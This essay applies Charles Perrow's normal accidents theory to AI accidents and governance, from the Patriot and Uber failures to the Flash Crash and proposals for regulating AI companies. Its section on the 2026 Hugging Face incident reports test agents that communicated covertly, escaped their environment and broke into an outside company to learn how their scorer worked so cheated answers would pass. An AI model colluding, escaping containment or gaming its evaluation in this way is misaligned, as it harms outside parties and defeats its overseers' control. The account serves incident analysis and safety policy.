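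In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that both Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory overlook how armed forces buy and develop software. This process often produces confusing controls and makes it hard to fix weaknesses that appear only in the field. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in its software grew the longer the battery ran, and the corrected software arrived a day after the attack. Ding's explanation fits that case better than Perrow's, and it also covers the confusing "ready" setting of 2003.

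Scharre also argues from exposure. The two shootdowns made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion, but coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the possible encounters with Patriots ran into the millions. Suppose the chance of a wrongful shot is one in a million per encounter. Over two million encounters, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−2) ≈ 0.86

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to a simple machine with one weak part. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) likewise write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale. Perrow's claim was narrower, since he expected simple systems to fail too, but from component failures that people could foresee.

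On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

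This was a component failure accident, and the main failures were in design and supervision. Several failures combined, and 5.6 seconds left little slack, but the consequences were foreseeable because a car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians will eventually hit one, and a person alone watching a mostly reliable machine will eventually look away.

It is no longer true that few systems chain models together. By 2026 companies were deploying AI agents, which take many steps through software tools with little human direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) notes that the company trains and deploys systems in which agents delegate work to one another. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some companies to let agents respond first when their software breaks down. He thinks most repairs will work, but that one day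 the agents will make a difficult fault worse, and people will then have to untangle the original fault from the attempted repairs. His forecast is plausible, since safety measures also added to the confusion at Three Mile Island.

An agent's owner largely decides how tightly the agent is coupled to the things it controls. Operators can't choose how quickly a steam generator boils dry, which may take only two or three minutes, but a company can make an agent wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. A commentary on AIhub similarly notes that when an agent deletes a company's live system, people designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its use. But owners have a reason to remove the delays, because an agent that keeps stopping for approval saves them less time.

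### Markets and battlefields

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, gave four reasons to expect normal accidents from AI. First, AI systems are opaque, so operators struggle to trace errors and may not recognise a near miss. Second, many are fast and connected to networks, so errors spread before anyone can stop them. Third, the people who build and run them have other goals besides safety, such as meeting deadlines and protecting trade secrets. Fourth, competition makes everyone act faster and with worse information.

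Opacity and speed correspond roughly to Perrow's two variables, complexity and tight coupling, but mixed goals and competition do not. Perrow thought that commercial pressure multiplies small failures in every kind of system, which makes normal accidents more likely but mostly causes ordinary ones. Maas also allowed for exceptions, such as courts, which have time to catch mistakes in a model's sentencing advice, and healthcare or transport, where everyone involved wants the system to be safe. He thought neither protection would hold in a contest between rivals.

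The best-documented example comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

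Share indices that were already down more than 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the fall in futures, and prices soon recovered much of the loss. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier.

The Flash Crash was a normal accident, or close to one. The trading programs formed an unplanned feedback loop that ran too fast for people to understand. However, most of the programs worked as their owners intended, so the accident depended less on failures than Perrow's theory requires. The cause is also disputed. As Scharre notes, US prosecutors charged a London trader in 2015 with manipulating the market. If the charge was right, manipulation was one more cause, but the feedback loop would still have mattered. The pause in trading supports Perrow's view of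 coupling particularly well, because five seconds of slack were enough to break the loop.

Scharre and Maas fear a military equivalent of a flash crash, a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous weapons react to each other and escalate before commanders can intervene. Rival armies do not share their software, so nobody can test beforehand how their systems will interact. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no equivalent of the circuit breakers that regulators can install in markets. No such war has happened, and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours he still raised it as a question. In the closest historical case, in September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. It ended well because the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had time to think. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction.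 The flash war argument is therefore mainly a reason not to automate such decisions.

### The case against a broad application

Perrow narrowed his theory because of the year-2000 problem, in which a flaw shared by vast numbers of computers caused only isolated failures. He concluded in *Accidents, Normal* that the theory suits single, "hard-wired" systems, such as a nuclear plant, an airliner or one part of world finance. The links between such systems are often loose, and people can work around a failure in ways no engineer planned.

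A common worry is that thousands of organisations will depend on the same model. Scharre argues that thousands of identical weapons might all make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers would not. Such a common-mode failure could do great harm, but a thousand firms making the same error have a thousand separate accidents unless the errors also trigger or worsen one another, as they did in the Flash Crash. The year 2000 problem offers only limited reassurance, because everyone knew the date in advance and spent years preparing, whereas people will probably not know in advance when a hidden flaw in a model will cause failures.

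Writers on AI also use examples that Perrow did not consider normal accidents. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as he outlined, and Scharre and Maas list the space shuttle Challenger as a normal accident. Maas cites the 1984 edition of Perrow's book for Challenger, although the shuttle was not lost until 1986. Perrow blamed the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters on large, avoidable mistakes, so treating them as normal accidents makes preventable accidents look inevitable.

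By contrast, Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were well known, and that organisations did not act on them. Challenger best supports this argument. Some engineers knew about the problem with the seals that failed, but earlier flights had survived seal damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because no disaster has followed. If most AI accidents are like this, Perrow's theory will explain few of them.

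### Misalignment is a different problem

Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend. Perrow's theory does not cover this. The valves at Three Mile Island had no goal, and the failures there coincided by chance. A misaligned system is more like Sagan's guard who turns out to be a thief. Two independent safeguards rarely fail at once by chance, but an agent trying to get past them can keep testing the first until it finds a weakness and then start on the second, so the low odds of a coincidence are no protection. Slack is also less useful, because it gives both the staff and the agent more time.

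Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people do not want, and uses Perrow only for the separate question of whether harm follows a simple or a tangled path. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise separate misalignment from organisational failure and competitive deployment, because these may need different safeguards. This is the sensible way to use Perrow's theory, which can help explain how trouble spreads once a misaligned system has started it.

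### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Agents that were supposed to work separately and offline began to communicate, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigation identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents already knew how to produce the answers to their test. They attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating.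 OpenAI later said that its version of the scorer did not check for cheating.

The incident was complex in Perrow's sense. OpenAI had meant to isolate the test runs, but they shared an internal service, and messages from some agents changed what others did. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm outside systems, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the importance of the agents' communication, which another team had noticed in May.

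For most of its course, however, the incident was loosely coupled. The first message dates from 12 May, and the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to the agents' message board, and that they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

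By Perrow's criteria, this was a component failure accident on OpenAI's part, not a normal accident, although misaligned agents set it off. Staff had weeks to stop the tests and could have foreseen that capable hacking agents might misbehave without close monitoring. Perrow might have objected that warnings look clear only afterwards, and OpenAI admits to "the benefit of hindsight". But its staff had traced the June alert to the agents, so the warning was not like a memo left unread among thousands. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident in arguing that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA did, and the June decision fits that account better than Perrow's.

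Neither theory explains why the agents attacked. OpenAI found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that might have had no solution. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack. Axios reports that in an earlier training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. This part of the story is closest to Perrow's theory, because two minor faults, broken tools and a badly aimed reward, may together have reinforced the behaviour behind the attack.

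## Perrow on power and policy, and what AI governance writers take from him

Perrow wanted his theory to help governments decide which dangerous technologies to keep. He also thought that so many risky systems exist partly because the people who build them rarely suffer most when the systems fail. Writers on AI governance have borrowed a good deal from his account of how accidents happen, but much less from these arguments about policy and power.

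### Abandon, restrict or improve

At the end of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow rated technologies on two scales. The first was catastrophic potential, the capacity of a component failure accident or a normal accident to kill hundreds of people at once or shorten the lives of many more. The second was the cost of alternatives, meaning what society would pay to get the same benefits another way. He then sorted the technologies into three groups, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*.

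| Policy | When Perrow recommended it | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandon** | High catastrophic potential, cheap alternatives | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| **Restrict** | Somewhat lower potential or costlier alternatives | Some shipping, recombinant DNA |
| **Tolerate and improve** | Low potential, very costly alternatives, or both | Chemical plants, air traffic control, mining, highways |

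Perrow did not decide which technologies to keep by complexity and coupling alone. He classed both chemical plants and nuclear reactors as complex and tightly coupled, but he would have kept the chemical plants because their owners had strong financial reasons to run them safely and replacing them would be very expensive.

That judgement soon looked too favourable. In December 1984, the year the book came out, gas from a pesticide plant at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by the estimate in *Accidents, Normal*. Perrow's case against nuclear power counted accidents but left out the harm that burning coal and oil does in normal operation. If closing reactors means burning more coal, the deaths from the extra smoke are part of the cost of the alternative, which is then no longer low.

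Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, was new when Perrow wrote. Scientists had paused some experiments in 1974, and the US National Institutes of Health issued containment rules in 1976 but began relaxing them within a few years. Perrow feared that an altered organism would interact with its surroundings in ways its makers had not imagined. He called such events eco-system accidents, because they reveal a link between human-made and natural systems that the designers thought were separate. An escaped organism can also multiply, and nobody can recall it. He still expected large benefits from the research, so he wanted to limit it rather than end it. Genetic engineering has since become routine in medicine and farming without any confirmed catastrophe of this kind.

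### Why Perrow distrusted risk assessment

Governments and companies usually judge such technologies by quantitative risk assessment, which multiplies the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. Suppose a plant has one chance in a million each year of killing 50,000 people. The expected loss is

0.000001 × 50,000 = 0.05 deaths a year

which is the same as for a road junction where one person dies every twenty years. An assessor who looks only at this number would treat the two alike.

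Perrow thought the probabilities for new technologies were largely guesswork. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of them came from reactors as large as the one that failed. The Ohio University reviewer adds the space shuttle as an example. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers closer to the equipment thought it was one in 100 or 200. The programme ended with two losses in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

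Perrow also objected that the calculation treats all deaths as equivalent. Fifty deaths on a state's roads over a holiday weekend count the same as fifty deaths in a town of 100 people, although the deaths in the town destroy a community. The total also doesn't show whether the people who bear the risk get the benefits.

Perrow based these objections on a distinction between three kinds of rationality. Absolute rationality is the calculation that economists and engineers prefer. Bounded, or limited, rationality is the reasoning psychologists find when they test people on hard problems and see them take shortcuts. Some risk assessors used those findings to explain why the public feared nuclear power more than the estimated risks justified. Perrow thought most people live by the third kind, social rationality. They differ in what they are good at, depend on one another, and care about how a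 death happens and what it does to the survivors.

In one survey Perrow used, experts and members of the public rated thirty activities. The two groups largely agreed on which ones people dreaded or could not control, but disagreed about which were riskiest overall. The experts' risk ratings mostly followed expected deaths, while the public gave more weight to uncertainty, catastrophe and harm to future generations. Perrow reasonably concluded that the public was weighing things the experts had left out. But he went too far in writing that society should avoid any technology that causes even mistaken fear, because "unreasonable fears are nevertheless real fears". Under that rule, a false rumour would be enough to stop a vaccine. By 2001 he was himself warning that people can easily stir up unwarranted fears.

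### Who builds the system and who gets hurt

Perrow divided accident victims into four groups: the workers who run a system, its other users (such as passengers), bystanders, and future generations. He thought the risk was harder to justify for each successive group. Workers are paid and have at least some say, unlike people not yet born.

*Accidents, Normal* gives an example of how owners can pass risk to others. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving its premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It hired more traders, cut its inspection staff and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up risky properties, because more premiums meant more money to trade. The company's trading gains covered its losses, but the public had to live with more fires and explosions. In another of Perrow's examples, US petrochemical plants gave their most dangerous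 maintenance work to poorly trained contractors, whose deaths did not appear in the industry's safety statistics. His general remedy was to make risk-taking expensive for the people who profit from it.

Perrow's emphasis on power led to a dispute with Diane Vaughan over the Challenger explosion, her main case of the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how NASA's engineers repeatedly patched the leaking seals. Vaughan concluded that the disaster happened because competent people followed their ordinary procedures, and that nobody knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives.

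In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow replied that Vaughan had let culture take the place of power. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching in the cold, but their own managers overruled them after NASA's managers objected. Perrow better explains the decision to launch, but Vaughan explains why the same engineers had approved earlier flights with damaged seals. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 also favours Vaughan. Many of the people had changed by then, yet *System Effects* describes how NASA treated falling foam as it had treated the seals, because something unexpected went wrong on every mission. The two accounts also point to different remedies. Better training might change what people accept as normal, but it would not have stopped Thiokol's managers from overruling their engineers.

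Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, applied Perrow's theory to the 2008 financial collapse and concluded that governments should make finance simpler and less tightly coupled. Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, agreed that finance was complex and tightly coupled but denied that this caused the collapse. He argued that leading financiers had weakened the rules for their own benefit, knowing the danger to their firms, their clients and society. Complexity and coupling, he wrote, "only made deception easier" and spread the damage further.

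Perrow called his evidence anecdotal, and it is better evidence that warnings existed than that the people in charge believed them. When Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed, their heads lost most of their large holdings in the firms, although they had already made a great deal from pay and share sales. Still, Perrow deserves credit for refusing to use his theory to excuse people he thought had acted knowingly.

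### Smaller targets

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow extended the argument to storms and terrorism. He thought governments relied too much on preventing and responding to disasters, both of which organisations often do badly, and too little on limiting the damage a disaster could do. He wanted to shrink concentrations of hazardous materials, of people in dangerous places, and of economic power in vital industries. He was concerned, for example, about the chlorine that railways carry through cities in 90-ton tank cars. A water plant that switches to a safer disinfectant gives terrorists less to attack and also removes the danger from a derailment.

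Perrow treated software in the same way. Most computers ran Microsoft's operating system, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them, and he blamed the company's market power for this monoculture. His worry was sound. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines and grounded flights around the world. This was a component failure that spread globally because so many computers ran the same software.

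The Fukushima disaster of 2011 combined several of his themes. A tsunami flooded almost all of the plant's emergency generators, most of which were in basements, and three reactors melted down. The owner had calculated three years earlier that a wave that high was possible. Perrow wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year about failed regulation and ignored warnings, which would make Fukushima largely a preventable accident. But he also argued that some systems are too dangerous to exist however hard people try. He had warned in 2001 about storing spent fuel on top of reactors, and for days after the tsunami officials feared that one such pool had boiled dry. (It had not.)

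In a second article, published in 2013, he accused governments and the nuclear industry of habitually playing down the harm from radiation. The evidence on Fukushima is mostly against him. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no health effects among residents that it could attribute directly to radiation, while the evacuation and its aftermath contributed to more than 2,000 deaths.

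### Slack, variety and incident reports

Maas's recommendations for AI are the closest to Perrow's own. He wanted regulators to make AI systems less opaque or less tightly coupled where possible, and to limit a system's speed and autonomy outside the setting it was designed for. He thought this was more feasible for AI than for a nuclear plant, because AI can be configured in many ways. He warned against relying on a human supervisor, who may end up as little more than someone to blame. In Perrow's terms, his proposals combine restricting and improving. He called them "largely speculative" and did not discuss which systems society should do without.

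Maas also proposed countering monoculture by using a variety of AI designs, so that one flaw would not disable every system at once. But variety does little to stop systems from triggering harmful reactions in one another. The trading programs in the 2010 Flash Crash belonged to different firms, and rival armies' weapons would differ too. Variety could even make their interactions harder to predict.

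Sharing incident reports, another of his proposals, has a better record. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a set of extracts from Perrow's book, describes how a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974 after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and the controllers' instructions. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots of the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but TWA had none. An earlier government scheme had failed because pilots and controllers did not support it. The one set up after the crash succeeded because NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, ran it, and because people who reported incidents had immunity in all but extreme cases. It soon received over 4,000 reports a year. An AI company would similarly need some assurance that its reports would not go straight to its competitors or to a prosecutor.

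### AI companies as high-reliability organisations

Other writers on AI take more from Perrow's rivals. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) argued that an AI system and the people around it must work as one high-reliability organisation. Dietterich wanted AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses, and to send each problem to the person best able to handle it. He also wanted them to monitor the people they work with for overconfidence or inattention, and to have the authority to halt operations.

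Dietterich's second lesson was stricter: nobody should deploy AI where the organisation using it cannot be highly reliable. He compared two uses of face recognition. At 15 public events, the South Wales Police caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so

2,451 ÷ (2,451 + 234) ≈ 0.913

or about 91% of the alarms were wrong. A control room could manage this by having staff check every alarm. An officer whose body camera gives a false alarm during an armed confrontation has no time to check. This is restriction in Perrow's sense, and it depends on slack, although Dietterich does not put it that way. Perrow would have been warier of an AI that can halt operations, because it is one more safety device that can fail or mislead.

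Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), likewise accept that accidents in complex systems are hard to avoid and want AI companies to learn from high-reliability organisations. They recommend internal auditors, a chief risk officer, staged releases, loose coupling and several layers of defence, as in Reason's Swiss cheese model. These are sensible ways to improve a company, but AI developers do not yet understand large models as thoroughly as aircraft carrier crews knew their equipment. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that OpenAI's former safety lead similarly called for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning before releases, though Perrow would have liked the planning more than the redundancy.

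### Competition and drift

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), argued that sorting dangers into accidents and misuse leaves out structural risk, which comes from the incentives and relations among many actors. Before the First World War, for example, railways let armies mobilise quickly, which gave each government a reason to move first even though no trains had malfunctioned or been misused. A safer AI model would not remove a similar pressure between rival companies or states. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, gives the recent example of Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models and explained that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

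Zwetsloot and Dafoe's distinction comes closer than high-reliability theory to Perrow's view of shipping, where the structure of the industry produced the errors. But it is mainly a way of finding risks, and does not establish which systems a government should restrict or give up. Perrow also asked who had arranged the incentives and who gained from them. Writers who discuss structure without asking this can make a race seem like something companies have no part in causing.

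Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to identify four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that never reaches the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies similarly write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies.

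Barkett and colleagues want safety teams that can stop a release without the product managers' consent, written replies to every safety objection, and independent investigators who publish what they find. They also want to put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to show that a model is safe before each new stage of release. Like Vaughan, they describe the problem as one without villains. The 737 MAX fits that description poorly, since Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the software involved in the crashes. The main remedies Barkett and colleagues propose would move authority away from managers under pressure to ship, as Perrow would have wanted.

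They admit that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it, because companies that were learning from experience might also revise their policies often. They propose checking whether changes to safety policies follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift.

### Self-regulation on the nuclear model

Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), takes the nuclear industry as a model. He argues that AI companies are hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness can push the others to follow and a disaster would damage them all. American nuclear utilities reached the same conclusion after Three Mile Island and in 1979 founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results with company heads.

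The comparison is encouraging, but the utilities had two advantages. Most were regional monopolies, so a company that slowed down for safety did not lose customers to a rival. They also had a regulator that could close their plants. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its problems fixed. Bhardwaj himself calls government regulation of AI essential. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) draws the same lesson from finance, that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

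Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, suggests backing self-regulation with financial incentives through an insurer that the AI companies would own together. The insurer would enforce standards and have the companies review each other's incidents. This would make risk more expensive for those who create it, as Perrow wanted, as long as the insurer kept caring about its losses, which Perrow's currency-trading reinsurer had stopped doing.

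### Whether abandoning AI is an option

All of these proposals would keep AI and try to make it safer. Bianchi and colleagues say in their paper on AI accidents that abandoning AI is not an option. That is probably true of AI in general, but Perrow would have asked about each kind of system separately. We would lose far less by giving up face recognition in police body cameras than by giving up machine translation. How much we would lose by giving up a system far more capable than any human depends on how much of its benefit weaker systems could provide.

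Two 2026 proposals from a separate political debate roughly match the stricter options on Perrow's chart. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is close to "abandon". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that it would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is close to "restrict". It proposes that governments be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

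Either policy would need an authority that can make a company stop. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed that power and mandatory incident reporting among the things missing from the country's AI rules.
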